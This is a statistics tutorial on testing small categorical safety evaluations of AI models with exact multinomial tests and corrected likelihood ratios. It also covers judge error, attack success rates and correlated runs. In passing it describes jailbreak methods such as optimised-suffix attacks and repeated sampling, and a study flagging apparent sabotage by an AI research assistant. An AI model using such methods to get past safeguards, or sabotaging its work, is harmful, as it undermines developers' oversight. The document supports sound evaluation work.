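# Exact multinomial tests and Williams-corrected likelihood ratios for small categorical safety evaluations of AI models

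## What a small categorical safety evaluation can test

A categorical safety evaluation is a set of attempts, called runs, to draw unwanted behaviour out of an AI model, where each run ends in one of a few named outcomes. Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often use three outcome categories: the model refuses, partly complies, or completes the harmful task. The result of the evaluation is the number of runs in each category. Goodness-of-fit tests measure how badly these counts fit probabilities fixed in advance. Karl Pearson introduced the best known of these tests in 1900. In their usual form, the tests rely on an approximation that improves as the counts grow. But a safety evaluation may stop at ten or twenty runs, so a rare but dangerous category may have an expected count below one.

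### Why there are so few runs

Cost limits the number of examples in an evaluation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe how evaluators have turned from general to specialised benchmarks, which test expert knowledge or long chains of tool use and often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. They cite a set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of about $2 million.

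Evaluations take longer to run when they test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to break into. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve runs at $168 cost about $2,000, so the building and waiting time probably matter more than the usage bill.

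Evaluations with human participants are no larger. Reflection, which developed the model Beam, had novices draw up a plan for a biological weapon using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and a subject-matter expert graded the plans. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 9 of the 10 participants with Beam and 8 of the 10 with Kimi K3 scored zero, and the difference was not statistically significant.

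Having another model do the grading saves labour, but people still have to check the grades. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used a model to flag transcripts in which an AI research assistant seemed to sabotage its work. They then read a subset of the flagged transcripts themselves and found that every flag in that subset was a false alarm.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found "virtually no existing guidance" on which methods suit evaluations with fewer than 100 examples. Arawjo's software package prints no statistics for fewer than 15 examples, so it would print none for the ten-run evaluation described below.

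### Ten runs against a written standard

This invented example uses numbers small enough to check by hand. A developer has a written standard for how its model should behave under a certain kind of attack: 80% refusals, 15% partial compliance and 5% harmful completions. A red team makes 10 runs and counts 5 refusals, 3 cases of partial compliance and 2 harmful completions. The standard's percentages are the reference distribution, and multiplying them by 10 gives expected counts of 8, 1.5 and 0.5. The model did worse than the standard, and the red team wants to know whether chance could explain the difference.

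The usual description of luck in this setting is the multinomial model. It has two assumptions. The runs are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds for another, and the category probabilities are the same in every run. (Ten rewordings of a single attack would strain the independence assumption, since a model that falls for one wording is likely to fall for others.) If the category probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability of getting a refusals, b cases of partial compliance and c harmful completions in n runs is

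P(a, b, c) = n! / (a! b! c!) × p₁^a × p₂^b × p₃^c

The product of powers is the probability of one particular sequence of outcomes, and the fraction with the factorials is the number of sequences that give the same counts. Counts of 5, 3 and 2 can arise from 2,520 sequences. Under the standard, each sequence has probability 0.80^5 × 0.15^3 × 0.05^2, or about 0.0000028, so the total probability of these counts is 0.0070.

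That figure means little on its own. Ten runs can produce 66 different sets of counts across three categories, and even the most likely set under the standard, nine refusals and one case of partial compliance, has a probability of only 0.20. A test therefore needs the combined probability of the observed counts and all other counts at least as far from the standard.

### False alarms and missed failures

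The null hypothesis in the example is that the model's true category probabilities are exactly 80%, 15% and 5%. A test statistic is computed from the counts and grows as they move away from their expected values. *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (Resin, 2021) defines the p-value as the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. If the p-value is 0.03, a model that met the standard exactly would produce counts at least this far from the expected values in 3% of evaluations. This is often misread as a 3% chance that the model meets the standard.

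Before the runs begin, the evaluator chooses a nominal level, usually 5%, and agrees to reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. The nominal level is the intended false-alarm rate, and the actual size is the procedure's true false-alarm rate. If the null hypothesis doesn't fully specify the probabilities, the actual size is the highest false-alarm rate under any probabilities it allows.

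With ten runs, a test's actual size can differ considerably from its nominal level. Suppose the red team looked only at the worst category and failed any model with two or more harmful completions. A model whose true rate was 5% would fail 8.6% of the time, or 1.2% if the threshold were three. No threshold gives 5%, because harmful completions come in whole numbers. With more runs, the possible sizes are closer together. For 50 runs and a reference distribution of 10%, 70% and 20%, Resin set three exact tests, which don't use the usual approximation, at a level of 5% and found actual sizes between 4.8% and 5.0%.

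Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how often the model actually completes the harmful task. If it does so in 20% of runs, four times what the standard allows, the red team would catch the model in 62% of evaluations with a threshold of two harmful completions, but in only 32% with a threshold of three. A pass at the higher threshold would be weak evidence that the model meets the standard, since a model with this completion rate would pass about two times in three.

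### Two statistics that disagree

Counting only harmful completions throws away the difference between refusal and partial compliance. Two standard statistics use all three categories. Pearson's statistic, X², is the sum over the categories of

(observed − expected)² / expected

The likelihood-ratio statistic, G, is twice the sum over the categories of

observed × ln(observed / expected)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty category adds zero. For the example the terms are as follows, with the factor of two already in the terms of G.

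| Outcome category | Observed | Expected | Term in X² | Term in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 | 8 | 1.125 | −4.700 |
| Partial compliance | 3 | 1.5 | 1.500 | 4.159 |
| Harmful completion | 2 | 0.5 | 4.500 | 5.545 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7.125 | 5.004 |

G, the likelihood ratio statistic, compares the probability of the observed counts under two sets of category probabilities. That probability is 0.0070 under the standard and 0.0851 under the category probabilities that fit the counts best, which are the observed proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%. The second probability is about 12.2 times the first, and G is twice the natural logarithm of that ratio.

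To turn either statistic into a p-value, most evaluators use the chi-squared distribution. As the number of runs grows, the distributions of X² and G under the null hypothesis both approach a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of categories. (Once two of the three counts are known, the total fixes the last.) With two degrees of freedom the p-value has an unusually simple form:

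p = exp(−statistic / 2)

This gives a p-value of exp(−3.5625), or 0.028, for X² and exp(−2.502), or 0.082, for G. X² is above the 5% cut-off of 5.99, and G is below it. Two evaluators with the same ten runs could therefore both follow a textbook method and disagree, because the one who used X² would report that the model departs from the standard and the one who used G would report no significant departure.

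Most of the gap between X² and G comes from the harmful completions. One term of G is negative, which makes the terms hard to compare directly with those of X². Subtracting 2 × (observed − expected) from each term of G makes them comparable without changing the total, because the observed and expected counts both sum to ten. The terms of G then become 1.300 for refusal, 1.159 for partial compliance and 2.545 for harmful completion. The first two are close to the corresponding terms of X², but the X² term for harmful completion is 4.5, because its formula divides the squared deviation by an expected count of one half.

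Changing the grade of one run can make the result no longer significant at the 5% level. If the red team had graded one of the two harmful completions as partial compliance, X² would have been 5.79 and its p-value 0.055.

The theory behind the chi-squared approximation describes what happens as the number of runs grows without limit, so it can't be used to decide which p-value to believe. A common precaution is to avoid the chi-squared distribution when an expected count falls below 5. For example, *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a study of harmful actions by AI agents with 240 responses per model in each scenario, uses chi-squared tests by default and an exact test where an expected count is under 5. In the ten-run example, two of the three expected counts are under 5, and one of those is under 1.

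Large-sample approximations can also be inaccurate in the simpler case of two categories, right and wrong answers. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and computed confidence intervals from the central limit theorem, which underlies the chi-squared approximation. Even with 100 questions, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

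An evaluator with ten runs can use the exact test, which sums multinomial probabilities instead of relying on the chi-squared approximation. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep G and apply Williams's correction, which divides G by a number that brings its average closer to that of the chi-squared distribution.

### A standard, a second model, or the same prompts

The example compares one model with a written standard, so the 80%, 15% and 5% are fixed numbers and all the uncertainty comes from the ten runs. This holds only if someone set those percentages as a standard. If the developer had taken them from 20 runs of an earlier model, with 16 refusals, 3 cases of partial compliance and 1 harmful completion, they would be uncertain too, and the evaluator would be comparing two models.

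A test against a standard can also reject the null hypothesis when a model does better than the standard. If a model refused 40 times in 40 runs, X² would be 10 and the chi-squared p-value 0.007. The evaluator would correctly reject the null hypothesis, since the model does not refuse exactly 80% of the time. But nobody would call that result a safety failure, so the evaluator has to read the counts along with the p-value.

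When two models have separate runs, the null hypothesis is that both have the same category probabilities. For example, AISI's test range The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, has two outcomes, solved and not solved. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. No written standard supplies the expected counts, so the evaluator has to estimate them by pooling the two sets of runs. Together the models solved the range in 5 of 20 attempts, so the expected count is 2.5 solves per model. The models differ by one solve, which is no basis for ranking one above the other.

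If both models face the same prompts, their outcomes are paired, and the totals leave out some of the information. Suppose model A refuses 8 of 10 prompts and model B refuses 5. If B's five are all among A's eight, the models differ on three prompts, and A is safer on each. If B instead refuses the two prompts that A answered and three that A refused, the models differ on seven prompts, five in A's favour and two in B's. The totals are the same in both cases, but the evidence for A is more mixed in the second.

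*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), which studies how language models handle requests that may be unsuitable for children, uses both unpaired and paired designs, though it compares each model with itself under different prompts. For separate sets of 75 and 43 queries, it uses Fisher's exact test, which needs only the totals. For the same 75 queries with and without a word that hints at harm, it uses an exact McNemar test, which counts only the queries whose outcome changed. A red team that wants to use a paired test must therefore record each model's outcome on every prompt, because the totals don't show which outcomes belong to the same prompt.

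## Preparing the counts: categories, judges and independent runs

A test of the counts 5, 3 and 2 is valid only if each of the ten runs is in the right category and the runs are independent. Before calculating anything, the red team has to decide where partial compliance ends and harmful completion begins, choose a judge (the person, rule or model that assigns each run to a category), and choose between many prompts and many runs of a few prompts. A poor choice can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%. An exact test doesn't prevent this, because its p-value is exact only for the counts that go into it.

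### Where partial compliance ends

Suppose the model answers one prompt with a short story in which a character explains the harmful procedure. One grader might call this partial compliance because the model kept to fiction, while another might call it harmful completion because a reader could follow the instructions. The table below keeps the example's five refusals and varies how the other five runs are divided between these two categories.

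| Refusal | Partial compliance | Harmful completion | X² | Chi-squared p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 9.79 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5.79 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 7.13 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 13.79 | 0.001 |

A more lenient line between partial compliance and harmful completion does not always give a more lenient result. With no harmful completions, five cases of partial compliance are so far above the expected 1.5 that X² rises again. A red team that draws the line after seeing the counts can therefore choose its conclusion, perhaps without noticing. It should write down the definitions before the first run, including how to classify the borderline cases it can foresee, such as fiction, garbled text and empty replies. The standard has to use the same definitions, since its 15% and 5% would be wrong if they were set for categories defined differently.

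Automated scoring tools use score thresholds to assign responses to categories. JADES, for example, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers them. According to *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), a score of 0.25 is enough for success when JADES sorts responses into two classes, but the top level of its three-level scale starts at 0.75. A response that scores 0.5 therefore counts as a success under the two-class scheme but falls below the top level of the three-level scale.

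In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) measured how much late grading decisions can change a result. The study put 100 harmful requests into each of nine published attack styles and collected 900 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Claude Opus 5 sorted the responses into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Deciding to count responses that explained how to prevent the harm, instead of how to cause it, as evasions raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. A rule for empty answers lowered it by 0.8 points, and reconciling three separate grading sessions added 8.2. Together these decisions raised the non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7% without any change in the responses. The compliance rate barely changed, because all three decisions concerned the line between refusal and evasion.

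### How far judges disagree

Bin Safi also gave the same 900 responses and instructions to eight judge models. The table shows counts from five of them. Kappa measures agreement with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
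| Llama-3.1-8B | 554 | 330 | 9 | 7 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 347 | 482 | 64 | 7 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 432 | 311 | 152 | 5 | reference |
| gpt-oss-120b | 370 | 315 | 204 | 11 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 349 | 305 | 223 | 23 | 0.68 |

Measured compliance on identical text ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge. Most of that range comes from three small judges, which labelled compliant answers as evasion. The instructions describe evasion as retreating into fiction, role-play or general overviews, and several attacks ask for harmful content in those forms. Bin Safi suggests that the small judges responded to the form, though the study did not change the instructions to test this. Without those three judges, the highest compliance rate was still about twice the lowest.

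Overall agreement can hide this failure. Llama-3.1-8B labeled none of 900 responses from a second model as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them. A judge that labeled every response a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. The number of responses in each class is more informative, because zero compliances alongside 180 evasions is a reason to read the evasions.

A single judge can also put the same response in different categories on different calls. Bin Safi called the reference judge three times on each response, and the calls differed on 12.1% of responses. If disagreements occurred independently at that rate, a ten-run evaluation would have about a 72% chance of containing at least one run whose category depends on which call is used. The earlier table shows that one such run can decide the result.

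People do better, but they also find fine distinctions hard. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of volunteers who graded the same 40 responses agreed on 85.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.80. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) had nine reviewers grade 40 responses and found a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict of safe or unsafe. Reliability was only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two judgments behind the verdict, which were whether a response makes the harm seem legitimate and whether it helps someone carry it out. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the benchmark's 859 responses.

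A three-category evaluation requires finer distinctions than safe or unsafe, so a red team should expect more disagreement than a two-category study would report. Splitting the decision into smaller questions may help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods with human labels and found that the two with the strongest agreement score parts of the response separately. One of these first checks whether the model refused, then scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

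### What an attack success rate measures

Many red-team reports reduce the categories to an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two such rates can show that one system is safer than another. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, the population of harmful requests, and what the attacker is allowed to do. A comparison then needs two properties that extra runs do not provide. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate measures its own probability without systematic error.

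Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's sampling settings, had a success rate of 89%, while GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt, had 31%. But the experimenters drew one response per prompt for GCG and 392 for Generation Exploitation, of which they scored the most promising. If a single response succeeds 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The difference in success rates could therefore come largely from the number of attempts.

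Chouldechova and colleagues tested this explanation on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. They gave it plain harmful prompts with no attack and sampled 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes the output highly random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% when allowed about 50 attempts, although that study used a somewhat different judge.

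Best-of-several scoring has the same effect on three categories. Suppose a red team makes five independent attempts on each prompt and records only the worst outcome. A model that meets the standard on every attempt refuses all five times with probability 0.80^5, or 0.33, and avoids harmful completion all five times with probability 0.95^5, or 0.77. The recorded outcomes have probabilities of about 0.33, 0.45 and 0.23 instead of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With ten prompts, the exact test would reject this model in about 94% of evaluations. A written standard therefore has to specify the number of attempts per prompt.

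The prompts themselves can make an evaluation invalid. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that answering them would supposedly violate, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A judge that follows the labels would count each answer to a harmless prompt as a failure, even though answering it doesn't make a model unsafe.

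### What a judge's errors do to the test

Suppose the judge labels 10% of true refusals as partial compliance, perhaps because the model declined politely and offered some safe advice. For a model that meets the standard exactly, refusals fall from 80% to 72% of the labels, partial compliance rises from 15% to 23%, and harmful completions stay at 5%. With ten runs, the exact test at the 5% significance level rejects when there are fewer than six refusals or more than two harmful completions. It rejects this model in 4.0% of evaluations when the labels are correct and in about 12% when the faulty judge assigns them.

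More runs make the problem worse, because the test becomes more sensitive to the judge's error. With 100 runs, X² would wrongly reject the same model about half the time.

Errors in the other direction hide failures. If a model refuses in 80% of runs and completes the harmful task in the other 20%, the ten-run exact test with correct labels rejects it in 32% of evaluations. If the judge labels every harmful completion as partial compliance, as the small judges in Bin Safi's study nearly did, the test rejects the model in only 3% of evaluations, less often than it rejects a model that meets the standard.

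When the red team compares two models, using the same judge for both is not enough. The expected success rate under an imperfect judge is

(share of true successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. For the first system, the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but also labels 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. They also cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately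 for each model and each attack.

### Correcting with a hand-labelled subset

An evaluator can estimate these errors by having people label some of the runs that the judge has labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Let s be the share of true refusals that the judge labels correctly, and t the share of other runs that it correctly labels as something else. If the judge reports a refusal rate p, the corrected rate is

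θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the example, s is 0.9 and t is 1, so a reported rate of 0.72 becomes 0.72/0.9, or 0.80. The price is a larger variance, which is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

where n is the number of runs, m₁ the number of hand-labelled refusals and m₀ the number of other hand-labelled runs. Suppose people have labelled 40 true refusals. For ten new runs of a model that meets the standard, the standard error of the refusal rate is then 16 percentage points, compared with 13 if every label were correct. Ten corrected runs carry about as much information as six perfectly labelled ones. With 100 runs the loss is proportionally greater, and they count for only about 38, because the uncertainty from the 40 hand labels stays the same however many new runs there are.

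With three categories, the evaluator estimates a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, and inverts it to correct the counts. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items in six categories with 200 hand-labelled items. One category truly held 250 items, but the judge put 312 in it on average. The correction reduced this to 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. They warn that rare categories need enough hand-labelled cases, and suggest merging categories that have too few. If 5% of runs produce harmful completions, a random sample of 200 runs would contain about ten.

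Correction by inversion also works poorly with a test of counts. It turns the example's 5, 3 and 2 into 5.56, 2.44 and 2, but an exact test needs whole numbers. If all ten labels were refusals, it would give 11.1 refusals and −1.1 cases of partial compliance.

Testing is simpler if the counts are left alone and the judge's error rates are applied to the reference distribution, which becomes 72%, 23% and 5%. The expected counts are then 7.2, 2.3 and 0.5. X² for the example falls from 7.13 to 5.39, and its chi-squared p-value rises from 0.028 to 0.068. But if the judge mislabelled 4 of 40 true refusals, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%, which gives p-values from 0.045 to 0.093.

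Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the hand-labelled set and the evaluation have different mixes of categories, provided the judge's error rates within each true category are the same in both. A red team can therefore look for extra harmful completions to label. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that a rival method, which calibrates the judge's numerical scores instead of its yes-or-no labels, gave intervals about nine times narrower. That method is less robust when the mixes differ. Making no correction can be worse than using either method. In tests by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was large.

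Human labels also contain errors. Two domain experts labelled 700 responses for *GuidedBench* (2025) and agreed on 93.4% of them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the evaluator treats such labels as the truth, the estimated error rates describe the judge's agreement with the human labellers rather than its accuracy.

A red team with ten or twenty runs can avoid most of this by having two people read every transcript. Lee and colleagues compared correcting a judge's results with using the same number of human labels directly in the evaluation, assuming the judge could score unlimited runs. On a benchmark of chatbot conversations, correction was not more precise with any of their seven judge models. For a category with a 5% share, their formula implies that a judge would have to be about 96% accurate, both on runs in the category and on runs outside it,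 before correction became more precise.

### Several runs of the same prompt

Even when the labels are correct, the runs may not be independent. Red teams often run each prompt several times because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Some prompts get past a model more easily than others, so two runs of the same prompt are more likely to end in the same category than runs of two different prompts. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. Under the standard, two runs of different prompts match with probability 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 66.5%. With a correlation of 0.4, two runs of the same prompt match about 80% of the time. With a correlation of 1, they always match, so repeating a prompt adds no information.

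The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the category proportions. For m runs per prompt, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Ten prompts with five runs each and a within-prompt correlation of 0.4 have a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.4, or 2.6, so the 50 runs carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Running each prompt 20 times would raise this effective sample size to only 23, and no number of repeats would raise it above 25. Adding ten more prompts, with five runs each, would double it from 19 to 38.

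If the evaluator ignores the correlation, X² is on average 2.6 times as large as it should be. In large samples, the chance that a model that meets the standard would fail because X² exceeds the 5% cut-off of 5.99 is exp(−5.99 / (2 × 2.6)), or about 32%. The same holds for G.

All this assumes that the ten prompts represent a wider population of attacks. If the standard concerns only these ten prompts, as it might for a fixed set that a developer reruns after every update, the differences between prompts no longer add chance variation. The variance of the totals is then 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, times what the multinomial model predicts, and the false-alarm rate of the uncorrected test is below 1%. Before choosing a correction, the evaluator has to decide whether the result is meant to support a claim about these ten prompts or about the wider population.

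Published reports often omit the information readers need to make that choice. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 328 prompts were run five times each and four produced at least one harmful response. The report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. Kaur found no estimate of correlation in any of nine such documents from AI developers.

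Kaur also warns against counting every message in an adaptive attack as a separate run. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has made one attempt. A second independent attempt must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

### Remedies for correlated runs

The simplest remedy is to run each prompt once. A red team that can make 50 runs would do better with 50 prompts than with ten prompts run five times, provided the 50 are different attacks and not rewordings of ten. If the repeated runs already exist, the team can keep one run per prompt, chosen by a rule that ignores the outcomes, such as always taking the first. This leaves ten runs, while the full set carried about as much information as 19 independent runs, but the exact test needs no correction and the team doesn't have to estimate a correlation.

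Dividing X² or G by the design effect lets the analyst keep all the runs. J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott developed this correction for sample surveys in 1981, using an average when the design effect differs between categories. Suppose the 50 runs gave 33 refusals, 12 cases of partial compliance and 5 harmful completions, against expected counts of 40, 7.5 and 2.5. X² is 6.43, with a p-value of 0.040. Dividing X² by the design effect of 2.6 reduces it to 2.47 and raises the p-value to 0.29.

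But nobody knows the correlation in advance, and ten prompts are too few to estimate it well. Even for well-behaved numerical scores, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.16, so if the true correlation is 0.4, an estimate of 0.1 or 0.7 would not be very surprising. An evaluator who estimated 0.1 would divide by 1.4 and still have a false-alarm rate of about 20%. An estimate of 0.7 would lower the rate to about 1%, but the test would then miss real failures. After the division, the test also still relies on the chi-squared approximation, even though the expected count of harmful completions in 19 effective runs is less than one.

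A Dirichlet-multinomial model describes the correlation directly, by giving every prompt its own category probabilities, which vary around the standard. It has one extra parameter, d, equal to 1/ρ − 1, which is 1.5 for a correlation of 0.4. Within a prompt, the probability that the next run is a refusal is

(0.80 × d + refusals so far) / (d + runs so far)

and the other categories follow the same pattern. The first run is a refusal with probability 0.80, and after one refusal the next has probability 0.88. Five refusals in five runs then have a probability of 0.57, compared with 0.33 for independent runs. To test the standard, the evaluator simulates many sets of ten prompts from this model and counts how often X² is at least as large as the observed value. This avoids the chi-squared approximation, but a single value of d estimated from ten prompts is as unreliable as the correlation itself.

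Another approach is to resample whole prompts. The evaluator draws ten prompts at random, with replacement, from the ten tested, keeps all five runs of each, and recalculates the proportions. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the proportions vary. This bootstrap needs no model of the correlation, but it can only reuse the prompts tested. If one prompt produced all the harmful completions, about 35% of the resamples would omit it and contain none. If no prompt produced any, every resample would have a rate of zero, and the bootstrap would show no uncertainty about that rate. Bin Safi resampled clusters in a study built on 100 harmful requests, where this problem is much smaller.

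Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulations of right and wrong answers with the questions grouped into clusters. They drew an overall accuracy for the model, let its accuracy vary from cluster to cluster, and checked how often each method's interval contained the overall accuracy. Intervals based on the central limit theorem were too narrow in small samples, even when adjusted for clustering. Bootstrap intervals also contained the overall accuracy less often than their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian analysis with a beta-binomial model, the two-category form of the Dirichlet-multinomial, came close to its stated coverage at every sample size.

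The Bayesian analysis uses a range of possible correlations instead of a single estimate. It draws 10,000 pairs of values for the overall accuracy and d from a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before the data arrive. It then weights each pair by the probability of the observed results under that pair, and computes the interval from the weighted values. With few prompts, many values of d keep some weight, so the interval widens to reflect the uncertainty about the correlation.

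This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the main data from the same model and prior that the analysis assumes. The method also did well when they fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%, but those simulations still drew d from the assumed prior. That prior gives a 50% probability to correlations above 0.59, so an evaluator who expects weaker correlation should check whether a different prior changes the answer. For three categories, the Dirichlet-multinomial replaces the beta-binomial, and the prior matters more for harmful completions because they may occur in only one or two of the ten prompts.

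## Running the exact multinomial test

Once the red team has ten independent runs with labels it trusts, the evaluator can run the exact multinomial test with little more than a spreadsheet. The evaluator lists every outcome that ten runs could have produced, calculates the probability of each under the standard, and ranks the outcomes by how far they depart from the standard. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the observed one. Only the ranking, or ordering, requires a choice, and the rest is arithmetic. Statisticians have argued about how to order the outcomes since the 1970s, and in the ten-run example the choice moves the p-value from 0.030 to 0.049.

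### Listing the 66 outcomes

An outcome such as (5, 3, 2) gives the numbers of refusals, cases of partial compliance and harmful completions, in that order. To count the possible outcomes, imagine ten runs in a row with two dividers that split them into three groups. There are 12 positions, and the dividers can take any two of them, which gives 12 × 11 / 2, or 66 outcomes. For n runs and m categories the number is

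(n + m − 1)! / (n! (m − 1)!)

The multinomial formula then gives the probability of each outcome under the standard of 80%, 15% and 5%. The table below covers the 21 outcomes with five or more refusals. The rest of the ten runs are partial compliance, so the entry for five refusals and two harmful completions is for (5, 3, 2).

| Refusals | 0 harmful | 1 harmful | 2 harmful | 3 harmful | 4 harmful | 5 harmful |
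|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1074 | | | | | |
| 9 | 0.2013 | 0.0671 | | | | |
| 8 | 0.1699 | 0.1132 | 0.0189 | | | |
| 7 | 0.0849 | 0.0849 | 0.0283 | 0.0031 | | |
| 6 | 0.0279 | 0.0372 | 0.0186 | 0.0041 | 0.0003 | |
| 5 | 0.0063 | 0.0105 | 0.0070 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 | 0.00003 |

The other 45 outcomes, with four refusals or fewer, have a combined probability of only 0.0064.

The simplest ordering treats less probable outcomes as more extreme. The outcome (5, 3, 2) has probability 0.0070, so its p-value is the total probability of all outcomes with probability 0.0070 or less. This total is 0.030, of which 0.0064 comes from all outcomes with four or fewer refusals, 0.0160 from all outcomes with five refusals except (5, 4, 1), and 0.0076 from (7, 0, 3), (6, 1, 3) and (6, 0, 4), which have more refusals but many harmful completions.

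Ties can cause errors when programming this test. The outcomes (7, 3, 0) and (7, 2, 1) have exactly the same probability, but a computer may calculate values that differ in the sixteenth digit and leave one out of the sum. Comparing probabilities with a small tolerance avoids the problem.

### Three orderings

The evaluator can also rank the outcomes by X² or by G. The test is still exact because the p-value is a sum of multinomial probabilities, and the statistic only determines which outcomes are included. For (5, 3, 2), ranking by X² selects the same outcomes as ranking by probability, so the p-value stays at 0.030. Ranking by G adds one more outcome, (8, 0, 2), because its G of 5.55 is above the observed 5.00. This outcome has probability 0.019, which raises the p-value to 0.049.

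Unlike their chi-squared versions, the exact versions of X² and G both reject the standard at the 5% level, although G only just does so. The orderings still disagree about other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | p-value, ordered by probability | p-value, ordered by X² | p-value, ordered by G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | 0.0070 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| (8, 0, 2) | 0.0189 | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
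| (5, 4, 1) | 0.0105 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

At the 5% level, a model that refuses eight times and completes the harmful task twice fails under X² and G, while one that refuses five times, partly complies four times and completes the task once passes. When outcomes are ordered by probability instead, the first model passes and the second fails.

The gap can be wider with real sample sizes. *XNomial*, Engels's guide to a software package for these tests, gives a genetics example with 100 observations in four categories, the rarest with an expected count of about 0.1. The exact p-value is 0.048 when outcomes are ordered by G, 0.020 when they are ordered by probability and 0.019 when they are ordered by X².

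Engels prefers G, arguing that a low probability under the null hypothesis means little by itself. The outcome may be improbable under every other hypothesis too, in which case it doesn't count against the null hypothesis in particular. In the ten-run example, (5, 3, 2) is less probable under the standard than (8, 0, 2), but it is spread over three categories, so its probability is at most 0.085 whatever the true category probabilities are. The probability of (8, 0, 2) reaches 0.302 if the true probabilities are 80%, 0% and 20%. These maximums are 12.2 times the probability under the standard for (5, 3, 2) and 16 times for (8, 0, 2), so (8, 0, 2) fits the standard worse by this measure.

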